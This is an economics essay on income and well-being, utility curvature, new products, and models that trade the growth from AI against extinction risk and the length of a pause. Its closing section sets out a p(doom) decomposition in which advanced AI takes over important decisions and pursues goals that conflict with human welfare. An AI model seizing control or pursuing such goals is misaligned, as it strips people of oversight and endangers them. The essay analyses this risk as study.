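In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found that well-being rose with the logarithm of income at almost exactly the same rate below and above $80,000. He prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones at random moments and collected 1.7 million reports of how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The studies that had found a plateau used yes-or-no questions, which cannot separate contented people from delighted ones. In those studies, more than 70 percent of answers from even the poorest group were already the most positive possible, compared with 5.5 percent of answers in Killingsworth's data. His participants were volunteers rather than a random sample of Americans, though their incomes closely matched the census.

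Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they divided the phone data by how happy people were at each income. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that, perhaps because money does little for grief or depression. In the middle of the distribution, it kept rising at the same rate. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The yes-or-no questions had detected unhappiness but not differences between happy people.

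The effect is small in all these groups. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. That is 1.2 points per doubling, so a hundredfold increase would add about eight points if the pattern continued. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much for people's feelings as having a headache. A hundredfold increase is a little more than three successive fourfold increases. On this evidence, a year's delay would be about as bad for daily feelings as having a headache every day that year, or slightly less bad.

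*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use diaries and a German household panel that found no relationship at all between income and daily happiness. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which follows 33 European countries over time, suggests that weak measures explain some of these results. Using several graded questions about feelings instead of yes-or-no items, it finds that people in richer countries feel better and that feelings improve as a country's output grows.

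### People who are already rich

Surveys seldom reach anyone with a hundred times the average income. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe an early exception that compared 49 people from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth more than $125 million, with average earners from the same areas. The very rich were somewhat happier and moderately more satisfied.

Killingsworth has since compared his American workers with two wealthy groups from earlier studies. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that both groups were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy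 and people on middle incomes ($70,000 to $80,000) was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

That ratio is hard to reconcile with a γ of 2. Suppose the low income is $30,000 and the middle one $75,000. With γ = 2, going from $75,000 to infinite consumption would add only two thirds as much utility as going from $30,000 to $75,000. For the gain above $75,000 to be three times as large as the gain below it, γ must be about 1.3 or less.

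The gap may also be too large for log utility, which could explain it only if the wealthy consumed about $1.2 million a year. ZME Science, in *Money does buy happiness*, puts their median net worth at $3 million to $7.9 million, which would yield about $150,000 to $400,000 a year at a 5 percent return. Unless these people also earn large salaries, something besides consumption is probably making them more satisfied, perhaps security, success at work, or a cheerful temperament that helped them get rich. So the study is good evidence against a plateau at $95,000, but we can't infer much from it about the exact curve above that point.

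### Why surveys and choices disagree

Most of this evidence fits a logarithm. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms that could have found a plateau, and their estimates also followed the logarithmic curve. Log utility has no ceiling, but people's choices about saving and insurance often point to a γ well above 1, which implies that utility does have a ceiling. A few survey results also suggest a γ above 1. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, a global study, finds that a given percentage rise in income improves life evaluation most at about $665 a year. The effect is smaller at higher incomes but never falls to zero.

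Part of the disagreement may come from choices that reflect a dislike of risk itself, as Hammitt argues. Several features of the surveys could also contribute.

Survey answers on a ladder that stops at 10 can't keep rising with the logarithm of income forever. In high-income countries, people place themselves at 6.7 on average, and Oparina and colleagues estimate that each doubling of income adds about 0.3. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in income would take the average to about 8.5, and reaching 10 would require a rise of nearly 4,000-fold. The upper limit would flatten the curve at high incomes and make γ look too high, so it can't explain why surveys give lower values than choices do.

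*Respondents may stretch the scale.* With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption halves the distance between a person's utility and the ceiling. If people move up one rung each time that distance halves, their answers rise with the logarithm of income even though their utility is bounded. The logarithmic pattern would then come from how people use the ladder. Layard and colleagues tested for uneven steps and found that they barely changed the estimated γ, but their test could not rule out every kind of stretching. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tests more generally by re-estimating well-being results as the scale departs further from even steps, and it uses experiments to judge how large a departure is plausible.

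People may also redefine the top of the ladder as they get richer. A family that moves from a village to a city sees better lives than it had imagined, and may put itself on the same rung as before even though its own life has improved. Surveys would then understate how much growth improves people's lives.

*Well-being may affect income.* Cheerful and healthy people may earn money more easily. Oparina and colleagues also followed the same people over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, and found effects between a quarter and a half as large as in comparisons between different people. But they note that studies of Chinese twins and Swedish lottery winners give effects close to the worldwide comparison.

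The delay formula depends more on the shape of the curve than on its height. If reverse causation inflates the effect of income by the same proportion at every level, a dollar is worth less than it seems both today and under abundance, and the loss is still 4.61 years of consumption with log utility. Correcting for reverse causation raises the estimate of γ only if the effect is stronger among the rich, which Killingsworth's data on millionaires make plausible.

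People adapt to higher incomes, so they enjoy a pay rise most when it is new. Delaying abundance by a year postpones that early pleasure but doesn't cancel it, so they lose a year of abundance after they have got used to it. Comparisons between people who have long been rich and people who have long been poor, such as Kahneman and Deaton's, roughly measure that loss.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but a population does not necessarily grow happier as it grows richer. His evidence on growth came only from the United States. One explanation is that people judge their income by what others have, so they gain less happiness when everyone's income rises than when only their own does.

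A simple version of log utility captures this idea:

u = ln c − k × ln C

Here c is a person's own consumption, C is the average consumption of the people they compare themselves with, and k is the share of the benefit of an extra dollar that comes from getting ahead of those people. k ranges from 0, where only a person's own consumption matters, to 1, where only relative consumption does. When everyone's consumption rises M-fold, each person gains (1 − k) × ln M. If k is one half, a hundredfold increase for everyone would do half as much good as we would infer from a survey of rich and poor individuals.

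*Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute income and higher relative income both reduce negative emotions, but only higher relative income increases positive ones. Killingsworth found that income differences below $80,000 mattered more for negative feelings, while those above it mattered more for positive feelings. If both results are right, much of the extra happiness of high earners comes from earning more than others, so raising everyone's income from $40,000 to $4 million would not provide it.

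If people cared mainly about rank, a given income gap would go with a smaller difference on the ladder between countries than between individuals. But before any adjustment, Oparina and colleagues find that one unit of log income goes with 0.75 points between countries and only 0.57 between individuals. Richer countries also tend to have better health, more freedom and less corruption. Among high-income countries, adjusting for such conditions lowers the between-country figure to 0.22, against 0.39 for individuals there. Taken at face value, that would put k at about 0.44. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.22 runs from −0.35 to 0.98, which includes both 0.39, where k would be 0, and zero, where k would be 1.

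The evidence over time is no more precise. Oparina and colleagues find no statistically significant link between growth and well-being in 28 high-income countries between 2009 and 2019, but the data don't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. In low-income countries, growth is clearly associated with higher well-being. Using earlier data, Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) are more optimistic, finding that the world grew happier over recent decades by about as much as its economic growth would predict.

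Comparison need not explain the whole American case. Stevenson points out in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that if most of the gains from growth go to people at the top, log utility predicts only a small rise in average well-being. She adds that other changes can cancel the benefit of higher income. For example, the time Americans spend with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. She sees no satiation point in the data but doesn't rule one out at higher incomes.

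AI could bring such changes along with the wealth. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu warns that replacing lost wages may be easier than replacing what jobs contribute to happiness and meaning. In international data, people in poorer countries are more likely to feel that their lives have a purpose, though Stevenson cites research that attributes this to religion. Income surveys compare people in the same society, so they can't show what a hundredfold rise in income would do if most paid work disappeared at the same time.

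### Health, time and safety

Some of what people want is good for them whatever others have, so consumption cannot matter only because of rank. A woman whose migraine stops is no worse off because her neighbour's has stopped too. The same seems true of a free afternoon or a street without burglaries. *Determinants of Well-Being*, a 2026 framework for tracing causes, separates a person's relative income from the direct benefits of living in a richer country, such as better public infrastructure. If everyone became much richer at once, they could still get those benefits in full.

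Oparina and colleagues offer indirect support, concluding that if growth improves lives in rich countries, it does so mainly through conditions such as health and social support rather than household income. Killingsworth's data also suggest that more than rank matters, since people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the association between income and feelings. But people may compare these things too. A private doctor is partly a status symbol, and someone with a free afternoon may want friends who are free at the same time.

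This reply limits the discount for comparison but doesn't remove it. It also changes what people lose from a delay. If the valuable part of abundance is better medicine, its value depends on how soon cures arrive and how many people they help, and we can infer little about either from γ for ordinary consumption.

### What a year's delay costs on each reading

The table shows what a person who consumes $40,000 a year would lose from a one-year delay to a hundredfold rise in consumption. The satiation rows use Jebb's threshold of $95,000 and treat income as consumption. The comparison rows assume that half the benefit of an extra dollar comes from getting ahead of others. Losses are in years of the person's own consumption. The brackets give the equivalent in days of life, using Jones's value of six years of consumption for a year of life.

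| Reading of the evidence | Loss if γ = 1 | Loss if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No satiation, no comparison | 4.61 (280 days) | 0.99 (60 days) |
| No satiation, half comparison | 2.30 (140 days) | 0.50 (30 days) |
| Satiation at $95,000, no comparison | 0.87 (53 days) | 0.58 (35 days) |
| Satiation at $95,000, half comparison | 0.43 (26 days) | 0.29 (18 days) |

If satiation came early, the dispute about γ would matter much less, because the two values would differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of nearly 5. But the evidence for satiation at $95,000 is weak, so the top two rows deserve most of the weight. Taken together, the surveys support the column for γ = 1, at least up to incomes of a few hundred thousand dollars, but almost nothing is known about incomes between there and $4 million.

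The discount for comparison also depends on who makes the sacrifice. One person who gives up income to bring abundance forward falls behind the neighbours, so the sacrifice hurts more than the lost income alone would. If a tax makes everyone poorer by the same percentage, nobody loses rank. The tax then hurts each person half as much and the leap helps each person half as much, so the loss from delay returns to 4.61 or 0.99 years of consumption. Comparison therefore reduces the loss from delay when it is measured in years of life, but not when it is measured against a sacrifice that everyone shares.

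## How new products could raise the ceiling

Studies of happiness, taxes and insurance mostly compare people who can buy the same products, even if one household has $40,000 to spend and another has $140,000. Advanced AI could also change which products exist. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that utility levels off as people consume more of the goods available at a given time, but need not level off as new goods are introduced. If he is right, a high γ does not by itself mean that delaying abundance would sacrifice little welfare.

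Trammell imagines that the Golden Horde, one of the kingdoms that succeeded Genghis Khan's empire, had only one consumption good, horses. More horses made a household better off, but only up to a ceiling below the welfare of a middle-class household today. An economist of the Horde could have measured γ correctly, found it to be above 1, and concluded that growth had little left to offer. The economist would have been right that more horses would add little, but wrong about growth, because it could also bring new products that raised the ceiling.

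Trammell imagines that everyone in the Horde has a million horses and asks how someone in the middle of that society would fare. This keeps rank out of the comparison. A man who alone had a million horses would be a khan, and might enjoy life more than a modern office worker does, but that would be because of his rank. Trammell's intuition, which most people will probably share, is that the modern household is still better off than the typical member of this richer Horde.

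### A ceiling that rises with variety

In Trammell's model there are N products, all with the same price. A household with total consumption C spreads it evenly and so consumes C/N of each. Each product gives CRRA utility with γ above 1, and total utility is the sum:

u = N × [(C/N)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ)

As C grows without limit, u approaches N/(γ − 1). More consumption brings the household closer to that ceiling, and more products raise the ceiling itself. (The formula holds only for households rich enough to want some of every product.)

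With γ = 2, the formula reduces to N − N²/C. A household with one product and C = 10 has a utility of 0.9 and a ceiling of 1. Raising C to 1,000 adds 0.099 to its utility. If the number of products also doubles, utility rises by 1.096, about eleven times as much. Dividing these gains by u′(C)C, which is 0.1 here, gives the loss from a year's delay in years of today's consumption. The loss is 0.99 years without the new product and 10.96 years with it.

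How much new products add depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. With γ = 2 and Jones's numbers, which give an average American year a utility of 6, doubling the range of products would raise the ceiling from 7 to 14. The table shows the loss from a year's delay, in years of today's consumption, calculated with Trammell's formula from that starting point.

| Range of products after the leap | Tenfold leap in consumption | Hundredfold leap |
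|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% wider | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| 50% wider | 4.28 | 4.48 |
| Twice as wide | 7.60 | 7.96 |
| Five times as wide | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Ten times as wide | 54.0 | 63.0 |

The welfare loss depends heavily on how much the range of products widens, and still very little on the size of the leap. Widening the range by a seventh does about as much good as an unlimited increase in the quantity of existing goods. If it widens by half, the loss is close to the 4.61 years that log utility gives with no new products. If it widens more than about fifteenfold, the welfare loss exceeds the output loss of 99 years, because output valued at today's prices omits products that do not exist yet.

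The welfare cost of a pause therefore depends on which goods it delays. If existing AI delivers the hundredfold rise in quantity on time and the pause delays only a doubling of variety, each year of the pause would still lose the equivalent of 6.97 years of today's consumption. If the pause delays the rise in quantity and nobody was going to invent anything new, each year would lose the equivalent of 0.99 years.

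Under this model, egalitarians can also consistently hold that delay substantially lowers welfare. They can use a γ of 2 for redistribution, because rich and poor people today choose from the same products, and the same γ for delay, provided their case against delay rests on new kinds of goods.

### Complements and substitutes

The result holds only if products are complements, meaning that no amount of one can make up for the lack of another. In Trammell's formula, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one product with another, is 1/γ, so it is below 1 when γ is above 1. A household with two products and C = 1,000 has a utility of 1.996. Without the second product, its utility could not exceed 1, however much it consumed.

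Most growth models with new products assume the opposite. Since an influential 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer, they have usually treated products as substitutes. In a typical version, total consumption is the square of the sum of the square roots of the amounts consumed. A household that loses half its products then needs only twice the budget to be as well off as before. New products raise welfare in such a model, but spending more on existing products could raise it just as much.

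Real products include both kinds. Trammell's example of a substitute is a loaf of bread twice as big as the old ones, which gives people nothing they couldn't have had by buying two of the old ones. He interprets N as the number of goods different enough that people cannot easily swap them, so a new brand of toothpaste does not raise it.

### Why a better inflation rate does not solve the problem

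Economists have long known that price indexes handle new products badly. The usual remedy is to treat a product's arrival as a fall from its reservation price, at which nobody would buy it, to its actual price. Diewert and Feenstra's *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* compares ways of estimating the reservation price. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a version based on income, which measures how much income people would need without the new product to be as well off as they are with it.

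In Trammell's model, there may be no income that matches the benefit of new products. For the earlier household with γ = 2, one product and C = 10, a 5 percent wider range of products is as good as a 66 percent rise in income, and a 10 percent wider range is as good as having nearly five times the income. Once the range is 13 percent wider, no income spent on the original range is high enough to match it. A statistician can correct the inflation rate for the 5 percent case, but no correction is possible past 13 percent.

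Correcting inflation figures for better product quality also adds little to the estimated welfare gain when utility has a fixed ceiling. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* quotes research that makes this correction and finds that American consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, rather than the 10.3-fold calculated from existing price indexes. With γ = 2 and an unchanging utility function, the correction increases the welfare gain over those 90 years by only 8 percent.

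### Inferring variety from interest rates

Nobody can count genuinely different products directly, but Trammell shows that interest rates may contain a clue. In his model marginal utility depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the range of products both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. The Ramsey rule then becomes

r = ρ + γ(g_C − g_N)

where g_C is the growth rate of consumption and g_N is the growth rate of the number of products. Rearranging gives

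g_N = g_C − (r − ρ)/γ

Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the interest rate is 2 percent, time preference is 1 percent and γ is 2. The range of products must then grow by 1.5 percent a year, and in the long run utility grows at the same rate. An economist who ignored new products would infer a γ of only 0.5 from the same interest rate.

This bears on the equity premium puzzle in finance. Explaining the high returns on shares requires a very high γ, but people with such a γ who expect to be richer should save only if interest rates are high, and safe rates have been low. New products could explain both the high returns on shares and the low safe rates, since a dollar saved for later will buy things that do not exist today. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) uses a related model and finds that growth in the number of product groups encourages saving and lowers the safe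 interest rate, while swings in the growth of brands and quality make consumption riskier and raise the premium on shares.

The puzzle is only weak evidence for new products, because other theories fit it too. People may value future money because their neighbours will also be richer, or because they will have acquired expensive habits. Preferences that separate risk from time, like those in Barro's model, could also explain it. Trammell does not present his model as the likely explanation.

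The inference is also very sensitive to the interest rate. With the other numbers unchanged, a rate of 4 percent would imply that variety grows by 0.5 percent a year, and a rate of 5 percent would imply that it doesn't grow at all. If the same relation between variety and consumption held throughout a hundredfold leap, a year's delay would be equivalent to losing 205 years of today's consumption at a rate of 2 percent, 16 years at 4 percent and 0.99 years at 5 percent. Economists disagree by more than three percentage points about which interest rate to use, so this method cannot settle how large the loss from a delay would be.

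### An economy that stops inventing

Trammell takes the growth in variety as given. In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul (2017) asks whether an economy would keep inventing once people had enough of everything. In his model, people are fully satiated with a finite quantity of each good, but they always want more variety.

A planner who cared about welfare would never let such an economy settle into satiation. Suppose people consume 100 goods, each at the satiation level. Cutting consumption of each good by 1 percent lowers utility very little, because the last units added almost nothing. The output saved is enough to supply one new good at the satiation level. With the utility function Saint-Paul uses, the new good adds 100 times as much utility as people lose from the cuts, before counting the cost of inventing it.

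Markets can fail to make this trade. Prices in the model reflect production costs, so an inventor cannot learn from them that people place no value on a little more of what they already have. If people expect new products, they save more to buy them, which lowers interest rates and makes invention cheaper. If they expect none, they save less and fewer inventions are profitable. The same economy can therefore end up as a "consumer society" with steady work and many new goods, or as a "leisure society" in which working hours fall towards zero and growth is slower. In one satiated outcome, cheaper research leaves people with fewer products in the long run, because they stop building up capital sooner.

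AI could make research much cheaper, but that last result suggests that cheaper research need not bring a wide range of new goods. If a jump in output mostly brought more of existing goods, delaying it would reduce welfare only slightly.

Saint-Paul supports his assumptions with studies of how spending on each type of good varies with income. In data for 1968, spending on leisure services rose with income up to a point and then fell, but later data show no such peak. He thinks a wider range of leisure services probably explains the change. He notes that prices can also alter this relationship, as they seem to have done for energy after the 1970s oil shock.

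### Food and string quartets

The income leap, M, is a ratio of two levels of real consumption. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that such ratios can mean very little when the range of goods changes. Statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. This average would track how well off people are if everyone had the same tastes and rich people divided their budgets as poor people do. But the share of their budget that people spend on food falls from nearly all of it when they are starving to almost none when they are billionaires.

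In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. People can get only so much utility from either good, and the supply of quartets grows by just 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, its relative price falls, so spending shifts towards quartets. When each good takes half of spending, measured growth is 3 percent. It eventually approaches 1 percent, so output doubles every 70 years instead of every 14. People have as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well, yet real GDP ends up far lower.

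If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls again. The economy then has the same food it would have had if they had never appeared, but its recorded output is lower, because real GDP depends on past changes in production as well as on current production.

Real GDP still works well for many purposes. It generally tracks how well off people are across countries, and between booms and recessions, because those comparisons involve much the same goods. But Trammell thinks that, between two possible futures for the same country in 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. Inventing more kinds of goods can slow measured growth by spreading researchers across more products, and new goods often start out expensive and scarce.

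Trammell thinks full automation is likely and could cause explosive growth. Even so, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

This undermines the 99 years of lost output as a starting point for measuring the cost of delay. A future with a recorded tenfold leap and many new kinds of goods could be better than one with a recorded hundredfold leap and no new kinds. The delay formula also uses M, but with γ = 2, errors in M change its answer by a few percent, while leaving out new products can make the answer too low by a factor of eight or more.

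### How many new goods really raise the ceiling?

Some new products have clearly raised the ceiling. Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* points out that George Washington, who was among the richest Americans of his time, could not have bought an air conditioner, a television or antibiotics at any price. Medicines are among the most convincing examples, but they risk being counted twice. An estimate that already includes the years of life people lose when cures come late should not also count those cures as new products.

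Many new goods add much less. Aguiar and Waldfogel note in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* that digital music gave listeners access to a huge number of obscure recordings, but that even many of these may bring little benefit because recordings are such close substitutes for one another. Counting products would therefore greatly overstate N.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure the total effect without counting products at all. They start from the value of a life that the extra pay for dangerous jobs implies. It equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the rate

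g_VSL + ρ − i

where g_VSL is the growth rate of the value people place on a life and i is the interest rate. Between 1940 and 2024, their figures for the United States are 6.0 percent for the value of a life, 1 percent for time preference and 4.7 percent for the interest rate, all in current dollars. Lifetime utility then grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. Another series for the value of a life gives a fivefold rise. The conventional method, which puts consumption growth into a fixed utility function, gives only a doubling.

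New products could account for the gap, but so could other changes. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell mentions that people may have become more afraid of death because fewer of them believe in heaven, or that the value of a life may have risen more slowly than the data show. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since on these figures lifetime utility fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, when personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived. The whole result depends on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones calculate that if the right rate is four percentage points above the yield on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

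Their main figures imply that an extra inflation-adjusted dollar was worth slightly more in 2024 than in 1940, even though Americans had become several times richer. Trammell does not go that far. He thinks new goods have softened the fall in marginal utility over history but have not reversed it. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, he said that new goods could in principle make people less willing to give up consumption for safety, but that this effect had "tended not to win out".

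Delay can cause a large welfare loss even when marginal utility falls. In his model, a dollar loses value whenever consumption grows faster than variety. If consumption rose a hundredfold and variety tenfold, an extra dollar would be worth a hundredth of what it is today, yet a year's delay would still be equivalent to losing 63 years of consumption. The figure of 0.99 years for γ = 2 is therefore best read as the loss from postponing more of what people already buy. The 4.61 years under log utility would be about right if the hundredfold rise in consumption also brought half as many new kinds of goods as exist now, which seems a modest assumption.

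## How curvature decides the trade between growth and extinction risk

People who wait for safer AI give up some consumption in return for a better chance of surviving. To compare the two, we need to know how much abundance would improve life, which depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones built two models of this trade, one in which people decide how long to run a dangerous AI and another in which they decide whether to adopt it at all.

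### What a year of life is worth

Both models start from the value of a life-year, v, measured in years of a person's own consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Being dead has a utility of zero, so someone who misses a year of life loses u(c). The divisor is the same one used to convert the loss from a delay into years of consumption.

Economists estimate v from how much money people accept to take small risks of dying. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. That is about the usual American figure, and Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life is based on it. At average consumption of $40,000, this makes v about 6.

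With CRRA utility,

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), when γ is not 1

v(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

If today's consumption is set to 1, v = 6 implies that ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. The value of life today is the same in all three cases, but it rises at different rates as people get richer.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. People choose the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

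e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

where c₀ is today's consumption. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything, and gains g × c × u′(c), the utility of the extra consumption. People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ

Population size and the discount rate cancel, because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

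| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to rise from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, so people who are only 57 percent richer already have too much to lose.

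If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not run the AI at all. Curvature doesn't affect whether to start, because all three versions value life equally at today's income. In each version, people should start only if the risk is below 1.67 percent a year. Just below that level, even people with log utility should be cautious. At 1.5 percent they should run the AI for less than seven years, compared with 40 years at 1 percent. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent risks for illustration, so the table is not a forecast.

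### Adopting AI or never adopting it

In the second model, people face the whole risk once, on the day they adopt AI. If they survive, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year for ever or becomes infinite immediately. If they don't adopt AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still better than doing without it. These are Jones's cutoffs when AI has no effect on how long people live:

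| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The 7.1 percent is easy to check by hand. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the utility of a year only from 6 to its ceiling of 7, because the first six units are mostly the value of being alive with food, friends and a home, which Americans already have. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven for infinite consumption, because a six-in-seven chance of a utility of 7 has an expected value of 6, the same as today's utility.

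But ordinary growth would close some of the gap anyway. With γ = 2 and 2 percent growth, the gap shrinks by 2 percent a year. Jones discounts future utility by another 2 percent a year, half of it for the chance of dying. Added up over all future years, the gap is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 units, whereas a gap that never shrank would be worth 1/0.02 = 50. That halves the cutoff:

1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1 percent

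The same method explains why fast growth provides much of the value of infinite consumption. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the remaining gap between the two is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 units, so fast growth delivers 16.7 of the 25 units that infinite consumption would deliver, or two thirds. By his own numbers, Jones exaggerated slightly when he told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity".

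The 93 percent figure has little bearing on any wealth people could actually attain. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling on utility is 106, nearly 18 times today's level, but reaching even half that ceiling would require consumption to rise by a factor of more than 10²⁷. With exactly log utility (γ = 1), utility has no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1.

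*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes the results as showing that explosive growth is worth the risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. That is true of large risks, but with γ = 2 and no change in lifespans, 10 percent growth is worth a risk of up to 4.9 percent.

The cutoffs also depend on the ceiling staying fixed. Houlden mentions Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise as new products appear. If adopting AI made the range of products 10 percent wider, the ceiling for γ = 2 would rise from 7 to 7.7, and the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 16 percent. If the range doubled, the cutoff would be 54 percent. (The 16 and 54 percent cutoffs apply only if nobody would invent these products without AI.) The case for caution under high curvature is therefore much weaker if abundance brings many new kinds of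 goods.

### Waiting a year instead of giving up

Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI with never adopting it. A delay loses only the gains from the years spent waiting, so waiting can still be the better choice when the risk is below the cutoff. Jones says in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

A small change extends the second model to cover a delay. Suppose people can adopt AI today at some extinction risk, or wait a year and adopt it safely. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, adopting AI safely today is worth 7 × 50 = 350 units, and waiting a year loses 0.98 units. So waiting is better if today's risk is above 0.98/350, or 0.28 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

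| γ | Risk that justifies never adopting, 10% growth | Risk that justifies a year's wait, 10% growth | Risk that justifies never adopting, infinite consumption | Risk that justifies a year's wait, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 0.70% | 93% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.19% | 7.1% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 2.6% | 0.15% |

The extinction risk that justifies waiting a year is 17 to 50 times smaller than the risk that justifies giving up AI altogether. Someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction rather than never have fast growth, but even they should wait a year to remove a 1 percent risk.

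A year's wait will rarely remove all the risk. Suppose it lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4.75 percent, and AI brings 10 percent growth. With γ = 2 that is worth a year's wait, since a fall of 0.1 percentage points would be enough. With γ = 1.01 it isn't, because the risk would have to fall by about 0.6 points. (Both thresholds are lower than in the table because waiting also postpones the remaining danger, and people get another year of life before they face it.)

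Delay can also make a technology that fails Jones's test worth adopting later. If the extinction risk today is 10 percent and γ is 2, never adopting AI is better than adopting it now. But if ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 1 percent, adopting AI after those ten years is better than either option.

### Growth without AI, and pauses that reduce risk

In Jones's first model, growth stops when people switch the AI off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year while the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent growth under AI, a 1 percent annual risk and γ = 1.01, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 or 3, the best choice is never to switch it on.

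This is a large change from the few years of AI that are optimal in Jones's version. With γ = 2, the gain from a burst of fast growth is mostly temporary, because ordinary growth would eventually have brought people close to the ceiling, while extinction is permanent. With log utility, being twice as rich as one would otherwise have been is worth the same in every later year, so the gain lasts. The change matters less if AI brings 30 percent growth, since ordinary growth is then a poor substitute.

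Houlden also looks for the best pause length when AI brings 30 percent growth and each year of pausing lowers the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent, a five-year pause cuts the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27 percent. His original results favoured a pause only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

A high γ counts against pausing, even though it reduces the welfare lost by waiting. One reason is that people with a high γ would run the AI only briefly. With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and no pause, they would run it for about two and a half years. The total risk would be only about 2.4 percent, so a short pause could not reduce it by much.

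A long pause makes the AI safe enough to run for longer. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had stopped at local optima, meaning choices that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that a corrected version found more cases in which people should pause. In a separate calculation with γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to pause for 14 or 15 years and then run the AI for about six. This result assumes that pausing makes AI safer at a steady rate. Houlden points out that a pause without investment in safety research might achieve very little.

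### A model that accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They revised the paper in April 2026. They consider AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people, and they multiply out four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of control is

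p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

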